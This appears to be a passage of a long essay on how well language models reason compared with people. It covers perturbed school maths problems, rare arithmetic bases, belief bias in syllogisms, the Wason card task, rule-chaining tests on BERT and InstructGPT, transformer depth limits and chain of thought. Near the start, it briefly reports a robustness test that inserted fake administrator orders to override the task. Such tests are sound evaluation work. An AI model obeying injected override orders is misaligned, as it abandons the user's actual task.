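Paraphrases, misspellings and irrelevant sentences hardly affected the reasoning model o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o mini's score fell by about 20 points or more when the text contained unnecessary material. None of these models was at the frontier by 2026, so the best models of that year would probably do at least as well, but Golsefid did not test them.

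Conflicting instructions lower every model's scores. The mildest added text suggests another approach, and the most severe is written as an administrator's order to override the task. Low scores here are not clearly failures of reasoning, because a model that follows the false order may be able to solve the problem and err only in choosing which instruction to follow.

Golsefid also made some problems impossible to answer, so that the right response was to refuse or to point out the fault. The models did this 92% to 95% of the time when essential information was missing, and 78% to 90% of the time when the problem cited made-up evidence. They did so less often when the answer depended on something not yet known (36% to 74%) or on something that doesn't exist (33% to 67%).

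The models did worst on problems with impossible premises, such as a child eating 12 of her 8 apples. Three of the four objected to these premises only 7% or 8% of the time, and otherwise did the arithmetic and gave a number. The best reasoner, o4-mini, was no better at this than GPT-4o mini.

The instructions asked for a numerical answer, which may have made the models less likely to flag impossible premises. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same models readily flagged missing information. The difference is probably that missing information prevents the calculation, while an impossible premise does not. For example, 8 − 12 has an answer, even though no child can have −4 apples. The models seem to check more reliably whether a calculation can be done than whether the story makes sense.

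Oddly, however, Phi-4-mini scored 47% on impossible premises despite being by far the weakest at ordinary problems. GPT-4o mini graded all these responses, including its own, and Golsefid had no people check the grades. Grading mistakes can't easily explain the gap between 8% and 95%, but smaller differences between models may mean little.

### Common and rare versions of a task

Models may do better at a task the more often they have seen it, even if the rule is no harder for a rare version than for a common one. Training on the exact test problems is an extreme case of this.

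Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues tested this with arithmetic in unusual bases, among other tasks, in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, which first appeared in 2023. In base 9, a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten. To add 27 and 62, one adds 7 and 2 to get nine, writes 0 and carries 1. Then 2 + 6 + 1 also makes nine, so the answer is 100. In base 10 it is 89. A person who understands carrying needs to change only one number in the procedure.

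Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4 was nearly perfect at adding two-digit numbers in base 10 but much less accurate in base 9, even when it wrote out its steps. It had not simply misunderstood the question, because it did well when asked for the number that follows a given one, which requires knowing where base 9 rolls over. The models tested were also better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are rarely used. The difficulty of the rule cannot explain this, because base 9 lies between 8 and 10.

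The methods that models use for small sums may make addition in base 9 harder. GPT-J represents numbers partly as positions on circles with periods of 10 and 100, which give the wrong last digit in base 9. If GPT-4 learned a similar method, which nobody has checked, it would have had to apply the rule for carrying in base 9 instead.

Thomas McCoy and colleagues gave a reason to expect such effects in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). A language model learns by predicting text, and a good predictor favours what is common. This helps when the evidence is uncertain, but it reduces accuracy when a rule fixes the answer and that answer is an unlikely piece of text. The researchers asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a simple cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet by a fixed number of places. It was right 51% of the time when the message was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an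 improbable one, although the decoding procedure is the same for both.

GPT-4's accuracy also depended on how common the task was. It was better at multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32 than at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31. The first calculation converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so it appears often on the internet.

In 2024, McCoy and colleagues repeated the tests with OpenAI's o1. The model did much better than earlier ones, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. But it was still more accurate, and needed fewer reasoning tokens, when the answer was probable text. So reinforcement learning had reduced the effect of frequency in this model but not removed it.

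This account explains some of the results with school problems better than others. It explains why a model might do best on the exact wording it has read. It also suggests why models subtract the small kiwis, since solvers need nearly every number in a school problem and every number in the standard prompt's eight worked examples. It explains less about the effect of new names and numbers, because 52 is hardly rarer than 44. Those changes did little harm to the better models even in 2024.

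People, too, find familiar calculations easier. Wu and colleagues accept that people might do worse in base 9 if rushed, but expect them to manage with enough time to think and correct themselves. That is plausible, though they did not test it.

### How children solve word problems

Mirzadeh and colleagues write that they would not expect changed names to affect a pupil who understands the mathematics. They did not give the problems to any pupils. They accept that people make mistakes, but believe such mistakes are very rare when people do sums this simple on paper. The Israeli college students who got only 62% of their two-digit multiplications right on paper are a reason for some caution about that belief, even if most school problems involve easier sums.

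The wording of an arithmetic problem can affect whether children solve it. In a 1983 study, Tom Hudson showed first graders a picture of five birds and three worms. 64% answered correctly when he asked how many more birds than worms there were, and all of them did when he asked how many birds would not get a worm. Both questions require the same subtraction, but the second describes something a child can imagine doing.

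Irrelevant information also makes problems harder for children. In 1984, Denise Muth found that sixth graders solved fewer word problems correctly when the text contained numbers they did not need.

The closest human parallel to the impossible premises is a French study from around 1980. Researchers in Grenoble told primary-school pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, then asked for the captain's age. Of the 97 pupils, 76 calculated an age from the two numbers.

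Older children make similar mistakes when the flaw is harder to spot. Lieven Verschaffel, Erik De Corte and Sabien Lasure (1994) gave 75 Belgian pupils aged 10 and 11 ten problems in which the obvious calculation ignores some fact about the world. One asked how many planks 1 metre long a man can saw from four planks of 2.5 metres. Dividing the total of 10 metres by 1 gives ten, but each 2.5-metre plank yields only two, so he gets eight. Only 17% of the pupils' responses to such problems took the real situation into account.

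These children presumably knew that sheep do not determine a captain's age. Researchers usually explain the children's answers by saying that school had taught them to expect every problem to have an answer and to find it by using all the numbers. A model trained on the same kind of problems could pick up the same habit. The instruction to return a number may also push a model to produce one, much as a worksheet does with a pupil. In both cases, the error is better evidence of how the solver understood the task than of whether the solver can add.

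Children's behaviour is a poor standard for systems that can solve research problems, and one hopes most adults would object to the question about the captain. But neither the studies of GSM-Symbolic nor Golsefid tested people of any age on the altered problems. Testing adults on the problems with irrelevant clauses would be cheap and unusually informative. If most adults answered that Oliver has 190 kiwis, the clause would be clear to people, and the models that answered 185 would have made a mistake that people don't. If many adults subtracted the five small kiwis, the problem would be at fault.

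## Syllogisms and the four-card task

Nobody seems to have tested adults on the problem about Oliver's kiwis, but psychologists have given adults deduction problems for about a century. The results show that people do not deduce reliably. How well they reason depends heavily on what the premises are about, which psychologists call a content effect.

Much of this research uses syllogisms, arguments with two premises and a conclusion that each relate two categories with "all", "some", "no" or "some ... not". Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard used premises like these in a 1983 study of belief bias:

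No addictive things are inexpensive.
Some cigarettes are inexpensive.

It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, because the inexpensive ones cannot be. Hardly anyone believes this conclusion, but the argument is valid. A different conclusion, that some addictive things are not cigarettes, is true but does not follow. If expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things, both premises could be true and this conclusion would be false.

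Evans and his colleagues told people to assume the premises were true and asked whether the conclusion had to follow. The table shows how often people accepted the conclusion, averaged over three experiments.

| Argument | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid | 71% | 10% |

Logic did influence people's answers, since they accepted valid arguments more often than invalid ones in both columns. But they accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions more often than valid arguments with unbelievable ones. In one experiment, they accepted about 90% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions. If accepting a valid argument and rejecting an invalid one both count as correct, the averages in the table give a score of 66%, compared with 50% for guessing.

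These mistakes depend on the subject matter, so they aren't random. There is some dispute about what causes them. Chad Dube, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit argued in 2010 that belief makes people more willing to answer "valid" without making them worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones.

### Four cards

Peter Wason published an even harder problem in the 1960s. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other. Which cards does one need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true?

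The answer is D and 7. The rule is false if the D has no 3 on its back, or if the 7 has a D on its back. Turning over the 3 is pointless because the rule allows other letters to have a 3 too. In 1970, Philip Johnson-Laird and Wason collected the answers of 128 people from several experiments. Only 4% chose just the two correct cards, while 46% chose the cards equivalent to D and 3, and 33% chose only the one equivalent to D.

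Familiar social rules can make the problem much easier. In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox asked students in Florida to check that anyone drinking beer was over 19. The cards stood for four people and showed "beer", "Coke", "16" and "22". Of the 40 students, 29 correctly chose the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, but none solved a version with letters and numbers.

The two versions differ in task as well as subject. The students had to find people who might be breaking a rule, while Wason's participants had to find out whether a rule was true. It may be easier to look for offenders than to test a claim, whatever the topic.

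### Theories of human deduction

Psychologists disagree about what such mistakes imply about people's competence. According to the theory of mental logic, which Lance Rips and Martin Braine developed in different versions, the mind contains rules of inference, such as one that leads from "if there is a D, there is a 3" and "there is a D" to "there is a 3". People make mistakes when a problem requires many steps or a rule they lack. To see why the 7 matters, for example, one has to imagine a D on its back, infer that there should be a 3 and notice the contradiction. On this view, people are competent at logic and most mistakes are failures of performance. But the same rules should work equally well for beer and for letters, so the rules alone don't explain content effects.

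In Johnson-Laird's theory of mental models, people reason without such rules. They imagine situations in which the premises are true and accept a conclusion if it holds in every situation they have imagined. They understand that one counterexample defeats an argument, but their memory limits how many situations they can consider. Belief bias arises because people search less hard for a counterexample when they like the conclusion. For example, few people would think of a world where cigarettes are the only addictive things unless they had a reason to look for a counterexample.

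Evans became a leading advocate of dual-process theories, which Daniel Kahneman later popularised. In these theories, a fast, intuitive process suggests an answer that fits what the person believes, and a slower one may check and override it. People can therefore reason logically but often don't. Evans and Jodie Curtis-Holmes supported this account in 2005 by finding that people show more belief bias when they have to answer quickly.

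Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued in 1994 that people treat Wason's rule as a claim about the world and choose the cards likely to give them the most information about whether it is true. If so, deduction would be the wrong standard for judging their answers.

For example, suppose that one card in ten has a D and one in five has a 3. The rule is as likely as not to be true, and if it is false, letters and numbers are unrelated. If the rule has probability x, the remaining uncertainty in bits is

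H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x)

which is 1 at the start, when x is 0.5. If the rule is true, half of the cards with a 3 have a D, and if it is false, a tenth do. The chance of finding a D behind the 3 is therefore (0.5 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.3, and finding one raises the probability of the rule to 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83. Finding another letter lowers it to 0.5 / 1.4 = 0.36. The average uncertainty left is 0.3 × 0.65 + 0.7 × 0.94 = 0.85, so the card provides about 0.15 bits of information.

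| Card | If the rule is true | If it is false | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 100% have a 3 | 20% have a 3 | 0.61 bits |
| 3 | 50% have a D | 10% have a D | 0.15 bits |
| 7 | None have a D | 10% have a D | 0.05 bits |
| F | 11% have a 3 | 20% have a 3 | 0.01 bits |

A D behind the 7 would refute the rule, but it is so rare that turning over the 7 is of little use on average. People choose D most often, then 3, 7 and F, which is also the order in the table. One objection is that this calculation treats the four cards as a sample from a large pack, whereas Wason asked only about the four cards shown.

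According to the other three theories, people have some grasp of validity. If one of those theories is right, a model that fails these problems might also have that grasp but apply it badly. If Oaksford and Chater are right, giving the "correct" answer is a poor test of reasoning for both people and models.

### The same problems for people and models

In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) compared content effects directly by giving people and language models three kinds of problem. They wrote new syllogisms and card problems because the published ones might have been in the models' training data.

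The models were Chinchilla, two sizes of PaLM 2, Flan-PaLM 2 (an instruction-trained version of the larger PaLM 2), and GPT-3.5. All of them date from 2022 or 2023, so their scores are out of date. The researchers compared only the probabilities each model gave to the possible answers, so the models could not write out any reasoning. The human participants were 985 people in the UK, recruited online in groups of 625 and 360. Each answered one problem of each kind.

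In the easiest task, people and models completed sentences such as "If seas are smaller than puddles, then puddles are ..." with either "bigger than seas" or "smaller than seas". Both usually chose correctly, and false premises made no statistically significant difference.

Syllogisms were harder, and content mattered much more. Belief and logic agree when a valid argument has a believable conclusion or an invalid argument has an unbelievable one, and they conflict otherwise. Readers can work out the scores for three of the models from the published statistics.

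| Model | Belief and logic agree | Belief and logic conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 75% | 44% |
| PaLM 2-M | 85% | 27% |
| Flan-PaLM 2 | 92% | 50% |

By the same measure, people in the 1983 experiments were right about 90% of the time when belief and logic agreed and 43% when they conflicted. PaLM 2-M's 27% on the conflicting problems is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so its answers mostly depended on whether the conclusion was believable. Lampinen and colleagues also found a significant content effect in their own human participants and in the other two models.

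The syllogisms that people found harder tended to be harder for the models too, even after the researchers accounted for validity and believability. If people did 10 points better on one syllogism than on another, the models did about 5 points better on average. The models were also less confident about syllogisms that took people longer. A similar correlation appeared in the sentence-completion task but not in the card problems.

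In the card problems, participants had to choose exactly two cards, so a random choice would be right 17% of the time. A realistic rule might require children to finish their homework before playing games, while an arbitrary one might require cards with a plural word to have a positive emotion on the other side. Most people did badly, according to the regression estimates for a typical rule.

| Participants | Arbitrary rule | Realistic rule |
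|---|---|---|
| Answered within 80 seconds | 8% | 12% |
| Took longer | 16% | 38% |

Only the slower participants clearly benefited from realistic rules, and even they did much worse than the students in Florida. Participants answered online for a small fee, so some may not have tried very hard. But an extra 50 pence for a correct answer made little difference, and Lampinen and colleagues cite 2004 research in which fewer than half of academic mathematicians solved the abstract version.

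The models generally did better than people. Like people, they did better with realistic rules, though for PaLM 2-M and Flan-PaLM 2 this difference was only marginally significant. People tended to choose the two cards that the rule mentions, like D and 3. The models made this mistake less often but more often chose a card to which the rule does not apply, like F.

These scores depend on how an answer is derived from the model's probabilities. The main analysis corrected for how likely each answer was without the question. Without the correction, the larger PaLM 2 solved over 75% of each type of card problem, but several models classified every syllogism as valid. The direction of the content effect was more stable. The effect occurred in nearly every variation where it could appear, including one in which Chinchilla was first given five solved examples.

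But when Chinchilla had to pick the right conclusion from all the possible ones, instead of judging a single argument, it was far more accurate than chance and showed relatively little belief bias. Dries Trippas and colleagues had similarly reported in 2014 that people showed less belief bias when they chose between a valid and an invalid argument.

### Validity and plausibility inside a model

Content could affect a model's answers because the model represents "this follows" and "this is true" in similar ways. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) tested this in ten open models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. The Qwen3 models are reasoning models.

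Their 1,280 syllogisms cover all 64 possible pairs of premise types and use ten sets of related words, such as labradors, dogs and canines. Half of the conclusions are true and half are false. If A stands for accuracy on one type of argument, the content effect is

CE = ½ × [A(valid, true) − A(valid, false) + A(invalid, false) − A(invalid, true)]

where "true" and "false" refer to the conclusion. It is 0 if the truth of the conclusion makes no difference on average and 1 if it decides every answer. The table gives the results for the largest model in each family, along with the 1983 averages for people.

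| Who answered | Valid, true | Valid, false | Invalid, true | Invalid, false | CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (1983) | 89% | 56% | 29% | 90% | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, immediate answer | 100% | 61% | 68% | 98% | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, chain of thought | 99% | 93% | 87% | 100% | 0.10 |
| Gemma 3 27B, immediate answer | 99% | 75% | 82% | 94% | 0.18 |
| Gemma 3 27B, chain of thought | 100% | 99% | 94% | 97% | 0.02 |
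| Qwen3-32B, immediate answer | 96% | 90% | 86% | 92% | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-32B, chain of thought | 99% | 87% | 98% | 99% | 0.06 |

Evans and his colleagues used only a few forms of argument, so the first row is a loose comparison. Even so, people showed a larger content effect than any of the ten models, including Qwen2.5-7B, which reached 0.42 when it answered immediately. Writing out a chain of thought reduced the effect in nearly every model, usually to below 0.1.

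To find out how a model represents validity, Bertolazzi and colleagues recorded its internal activity just before it answered. In each layer, they took the average activity for arguments the model called valid and subtracted the average for those it called invalid:

v_validity = μ_valid − μ_invalid

The result is a direction in the space of possible activity. Adding it should push the model towards "valid", and subtracting it towards "invalid". In late layers of Qwen2.5-32B, these changes reversed nearly all of the model's judgements. The researchers found a direction for plausibility in the same way, by asking the model whether single statements such as "All evergreens are pines" were true.

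The directions for validity and plausibility were similar. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, was between 0.48 and 0.64 in the two models the researchers describe in most detail. For comparison, the researchers tried directions for whether a request is harmless and whether one word is a broader category than another. The similarity of these to validity was between −0.17 and 0.13. This makes it less likely that validity and plausibility look alike merely because "valid" and "true" are both favourable answers, since "harmless" is favourable too.

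Adding or subtracting the plausibility direction while a model judged validity could change its answer, and doing the same with the validity direction could change its judgement of what was true. In nine of the ten models, these changes reversed more than three quarters of the answers in at least one layer. Models and prompts in which the two directions were more similar also had larger content effects, with an increase of about 0.06 for each 0.1 increase in similarity.

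Similarity cannot fully explain the content effect, because a chain of thought reduced the effect without making the directions significantly less similar. Perhaps working through the argument in writing gives the model stronger evidence about its validity, so belief has less influence on its answer. Bertolazzi and colleagues leave this question open.

They also tried to separate the two concepts. They took a model's average activity while it judged validity, subtracted its average activity while it judged truth, multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added the result to one layer. In Qwen2.5-32B, this reduced the content effect from 0.35 to 0.07, but accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. The model made almost as many mistakes as before, though they depended less on whether the conclusion was believable, so it must have had other difficulties with logic.

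For Qwen3-14B, they report that accuracy rose from 86.5% to 96.7%. However, they give exactly the same final figure for this model with a chain of thought, so one of the two may be a copying mistake. They also chose the layer for each model by its results, which tends to make an intervention look better than it is.

### The 2026 competition and newer tests

SemEval, an annual language-processing competition, devoted one of its 2026 tasks to separating content from form in syllogisms. The organisers released 960 training arguments in English and tested systems in up to 12 languages. They varied the wording, so that "all canines are mammals" might become "every canine falls under the category of mammals". In two of the four subtasks, the systems also had to ignore irrelevant premises.

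Fu, He and colleagues (2026) got a perfect combined score of 100 on the basic English subtask. Their system used pattern matching and a language model to translate each argument into its logical form, then looked up the form in a table of the 24 valid ones. The system in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) also reduced arguments to a standard form and checked them with fixed rules, and finished in the top five in every subtask.

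In these systems, a language model lays out the problem and software applies the rule, the reverse of the arrangement in Mohsenvand's adder. Their success shows that language models can help identify the form of an argument regardless of its subject, but it is not evidence that the models can judge validity themselves.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, had Qwen2.5-7B judge the arguments itself. They trained it further on arguments with abstract placeholders in place of real things, and it reached 96.3% accuracy. Much of this small model's weakness therefore seems to come from its training. Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026), in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, combined five model classifiers with a logic solver and reached 94.3% accuracy. The content effect fell from 3.39 to 2.85 on the competition's scale.

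That scale differs from the one Bertolazzi and colleagues used because it also penalises a system that recognises valid arguments better than invalid ones, even if the difference is unrelated to content. The ranking rewards high accuracy and a low content effect. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) argues that this can penalise accurate systems too heavily on a small test. If one of the groups contained 50 arguments, a single mistake would lower accuracy on that group by 2 points and could look like a content effect.

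The competition encouraged teams to use open models, so its results do not represent the most capable models. *BIS Reasoning 1.0* tested several versions of GPT-5, among other models, on Japanese syllogisms that are valid but have unbelievable conclusions. Reasoning models were nearly perfect, and Qwen3-32B scored about 99%. This is strong evidence that unbelievable conclusions no longer lead such models to reject valid arguments. But a model that called every argument valid would also do well on this dataset, so the results cannot show whether believable conclusions still lead reasoning models to accept invalid arguments.

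*Immediate Inference* (2026) found evidence of a more basic weakness in deductions from a single premise. For example, "no dogs are cats" implies that no cats are dogs, but "all dogs are mammals" does not imply that all mammals are dogs. Even leading models made systematic mistakes, and they handled negation and words like "all" and "some" inconsistently.

Logicians disagree about some of the answers to such tests. In Aristotle's logic, "all unicorns have horns" implies that some unicorns have horns, but in modern logic it doesn't, because there may be no unicorns. Nine of the 24 valid forms of syllogism depend on the older convention. Bertolazzi and colleagues adopt it but don't mention it in their prompts, so they may have marked some defensible answers wrong. This could lower a model's accuracy on valid arguments but would not easily produce a content effect, since the convention applies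 whether or not the conclusion is true.

### Shared cause or imitation

Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations for the resemblance between models and people. Models may have copied people's bad inferences from their training text. Alternatively, models and people may both have learned that believable conclusions are usually right, because most situations they encounter are ordinary. Relying on believability helps people act and models predict text, and it hurts performance mainly on logic tests.

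If models just copy people, the resemblance reveals little about where people's bias comes from. A shared cause would be more informative, because it would mean that ordinary learning can produce content effects without a specialized mechanism. In 1989, Leda Cosmides proposed that people do well with social rules because they evolved an ability to detect cheaters. Language models have no such evolutionary history, yet they also do better with realistic rules. This weakens the case for an evolved mechanism but does not rule one out, because the models learned from text written by people who may have one.

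Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the cause is the training text, where most valid arguments have true premises. A model would then see too few valid arguments with false premises to learn the difference between validity and truth. For syllogisms, this seems more likely than simple copying, because people rarely write down whether an absurd argument is valid except in logic textbooks, where the answer is normally correct. But everyday writing contains many weak arguments for conclusions that the writer and readers already believe, and a model could learn from these to accept similar ones.

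The card problems also provide some evidence against copying, because the models made people's most common mistake less often than people do. This evidence is weak because the models' errors looked more like people's under some other scoring methods.

One could test the explanations by training a model on text in which every inference is correct but most premises are still true. If the model preferred believable conclusions anyway, it could not have copied the preference from people's mistakes. Lampinen and colleagues recommend this general kind of experiment, in which researchers change the training and measure the effect on the bias.

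Even a shared cause would not mean that people and models reason in the same way. In Johnson-Laird's theory, belief bias comes from giving up the search for a counterexample too early, and a model that answers in a single pass has little room for such a search. Models are more useful for showing which assumptions a theory of human reasoning does not need. Chinchilla, a single network, was strongly biased on the sentence-completion task under some conditions and nearly perfect after a few examples. A mixture of biased and logical answers is therefore not enough to prove that people have two systems, although dual-process theorists may still be right that they do.

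## Chains of deduction from stated rules

A syllogism has only two premises, and its subject matter can distract people from its logic. Another kind of test uses invented or meaningless words, states every rule in the question, and gets harder only when rules and steps are added.

Suppose that Alex is a dax, and that the following rules hold:

1. Every dax is a wug.
2. Every wug is a fep.
3. Every wug is a blick.
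4. Anything that is both a fep and a blick is a toma.
5. Anything that is both a toma and a gorp is a zib.

Forward chaining is one reliable way to determine whether Alex is a toma and whether Alex is a zib. In each round, the solver finds the rules whose conditions all match facts known at the start of the round, and adds their conclusions to the list of facts. It stops when a round adds nothing.

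| Round | Rules used | New facts about Alex |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Wug |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | Fep, blick |
| 3 | 4 | Toma |
| 4 | None | None |

Alex is therefore a toma. Nothing shows that Alex is a gorp, so the rules do not prove that Alex is a zib. The procedure always ends, because every round except the last adds a fact and the number of possible facts is finite. The same procedure works for a problem with 500 rules, though it takes longer.

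### High scores from statistical cues

In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) tested whether BERT, an early transformer that reads a whole text at once, could learn this procedure from examples. Each problem had 5 to 30 properties, such as "happy" or "complicated", whose meanings were irrelevant, and up to 120 rules with one to three conditions each. BERT had to decide whether the rules proved a particular property, and it answered only true or false. The hardest problems needed six steps.

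The team generated problems in two ways. In the rule-first method, they chose facts and rules at random and worked out what followed. In the answer-first method, they decided at random which properties would be true, then chose rules that fitted those choices. Both methods can produce any problem in the range, and forward chaining solves them all. The team made 560,000 problems with each method and trained one copy of BERT on each set.

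| Trained on | Tested on | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.8% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rule-first | Answer-first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Answer-first | Answer-first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Answer-first | Rule-first | 66.9% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |

Random guessing would score 50%. Occasional slips in applying the right procedure can't explain the last row, because longer chains should produce more slips, and this copy did better at six steps than at two. A third copy, trained on both kinds of problem, was nearly perfect on both, but it scored only 55.2% on six-step problems when the team slightly changed the answer-first method to allow more alternative proofs.

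BERT used the number of rules as one cue. Extra rules can never undo a conclusion, so a problem with more rules usually has more provable properties. The right answer was "true" for about half of the rule-first problems with 38 rules, but for 93% of those with 80. When Zhang and colleagues balanced the training problems so that the rule count barely predicted the answer, accuracy on six-step answer-first problems rose from 57.3% to 68.1%.

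Removing every such cue would be much harder. The number of facts and the average length of the rules also help predict the answer, and cues are stronger in combination. Among rule-first problems with 15 facts and 58 rules of a certain average length, 99.1% of the answers were "true". These cues follow from logic, so nearly any collection of logic problems will contain some of them.

BERT's design allows it to solve these problems. The team set its weights by hand so that the first layer read the problem and each later layer carried out one step of forward chaining. This version solved every problem of up to ten steps. Like the hand-written adders, it shows that a network can carry out a procedure that it doesn't learn through ordinary training.

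Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT had not learned to reason. This conclusion is a little too strong for the copy trained on rule-first problems, which still got 96.0% of the three-step answer-first problems right. That copy may have learned something that works for short chains and relied on cues for longer ones. BERT was also far smaller than current models and could not write out its steps.

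### Choosing the next step

Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, examined models that did write out their steps. The best model they tested was a version of InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. They gave it eight worked examples, then a problem that took one, three or five steps to solve. They translated each sentence of its solution back into logic and checked whether it followed from what came before.

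In one example, Fae is a cat, all cats are carnivores, no carnivores are herbivorous, and all carnivores are mammals. To prove that Fae is not herbivorous, one first concludes that Fae is a carnivore. This also implies that Fae is a mammal, but that doesn't help with the proof.

InstructGPT usually reasoned correctly from one sentence to the next. In five-step problems with invented words, about 93% of its steps were strictly valid and about 6% were invalid. When a proof failed, the first departure from the correct path was most often a valid step that did not help prove the conclusion. The longer the model stayed off the path, the less likely it was to return.

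At five steps, accuracy fell to chance when the problem listed the rules in the reverse of the order the proof needed. When the rules were true statements about real categories, however, the model did as well at five steps as at three, because it could skip steps by using facts from its training.

Forward chaining avoids wrong turns because it adds every available conclusion instead of choosing one. InstructGPT could have done the same by writing a few extra sentences. So it seems to have been able to apply the rule of inference but to have lacked a good way of searching. Saparov and He also found much the same weakness when the prompt included examples of a search that backs out of dead ends.

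### The limit on a single pass

Forward chaining must run its rounds in order because each round uses the previous round's conclusions as its conditions. A transformer's fixed number of layers should therefore limit how many rounds it can complete in a single pass. Computer scientists describe this limit with a class of problems called TC⁰.

A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve it for inputs of any length. Each layer may contain a very large number of gates, and a gate can count how many of its inputs are on and compare the total with a threshold. The circuit can therefore do many operations in parallel but only a fixed number in sequence. Long addition and long multiplication are in TC⁰.

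Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that in a single pass a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰. They assumed that the model's numerical precision grows at most logarithmically with input length, which is a mild assumption because real models have fixed precision.

Chaining rules with several conditions, like rule 4 about the toma, probably lies outside TC⁰. Any problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length) can be translated into rules of this kind. If a transformer could chain them in one pass for inputs of any length, a fixed number of layers would be enough to solve all of those problems. Nearly all specialists think a fixed number is not enough, but nobody has proved it.

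The result applies only to inputs that are long enough, and Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a transformer may solve short ones easily. Rules with a single condition also allow a shortcut. A network that has worked out where every chain leads after four steps can join pairs of these chains to find where each one leads after eight, and then after 16. Ten rounds of doubling cover more than 1,000 steps.

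Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that a transformer's number of layers needs to grow only with the logarithm of the problem's size to decide whether a path connects two points in a network. They estimate that 32 layers are enough for roughly a hundred points and 80 layers for more than a billion. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for rules with several conditions, and most specialists doubt that one exists.

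Too few layers are therefore a poor explanation for failures on chains of five or six steps, and training is a more likely one. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity, But Only with the Right Data* (2025) cites evidence that transformers have more trouble learning to find such paths in larger networks.

### What written steps add

A model can use a chain of thought to spread the rounds of deduction over many forward passes. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much this helps for an input of length n in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*.

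| Number of written steps | What a transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | At most slightly more, with no known reasoning problem that benefits |
| Proportional to n | Follow any process with a fixed number of states, such as a combination lock |
| Proportional to n² | Find paths through a network of one-way links, and so chain rules with one condition |
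| Any fixed power of n | Every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, including chaining rules with several conditions |

In the proof, the transformer imitates an ordinary computer, writing one token for each step of the computation. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) treats the extra power of written steps as established.

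The proofs about what transformers can do use an idealised form of attention, which divides its weight equally among the best matches and ignores everything else. They also assume a slight change to how layers rescale their inputs. The number of steps may be impractical too. If n is 10,000, n² steps is 100 million, while Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example of how much text a real model can handle.

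The proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. InstructGPT had room to write out its steps and still chose wrong next steps.

### Problems with up to 200 clauses

Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, gave much longer problems to newer models. Each problem is a list of clauses that offer two alternatives, at least one of which must hold. The solver has to decide whether all the clauses can be true together. Here is a small example about people who each join the Red or the Blue team:

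- Either Ann is Blue or Bob is Red.
- Either Bob is Blue or Ann is Blue.
- Either Ann is Red or Cal is Red.
- Either Cal is Blue or Ann is Red.

Each clause can be read as an if-then rule. If Ann is Red, Bob must be Red by the first clause, so Ann must be Blue by the second. If Ann is Blue, Cal must be Red by the third clause, so Ann must be Red by the fourth. Neither colour is possible for Ann, so no arrangement works. Problems of this type are unsolvable exactly when the rules lead from some statement to its opposite and back again.

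The team wrote programs that generate five types of problem, so they could change one feature at a time. They tested seven open-weight models on ten problems of each size, with six wordings of each problem. One type consists of unsolvable problems built around a single loop like Ann's. The table shows how often the models recognised that these had no solution.

| Model | 5 clauses | 20 clauses | 50 clauses | 100 clauses |
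|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 100.0% | 96.7% | 81.7% | 76.7% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 98.3% | 88.3% | 65.0% | 51.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 98.3% | 65.0% | 40.0% | 45.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 91.7% | 93.3% | 56.7% | 40.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0% | 18.3% | 11.7% | 20.0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 83.3% | 41.7% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 95.0% | 15.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

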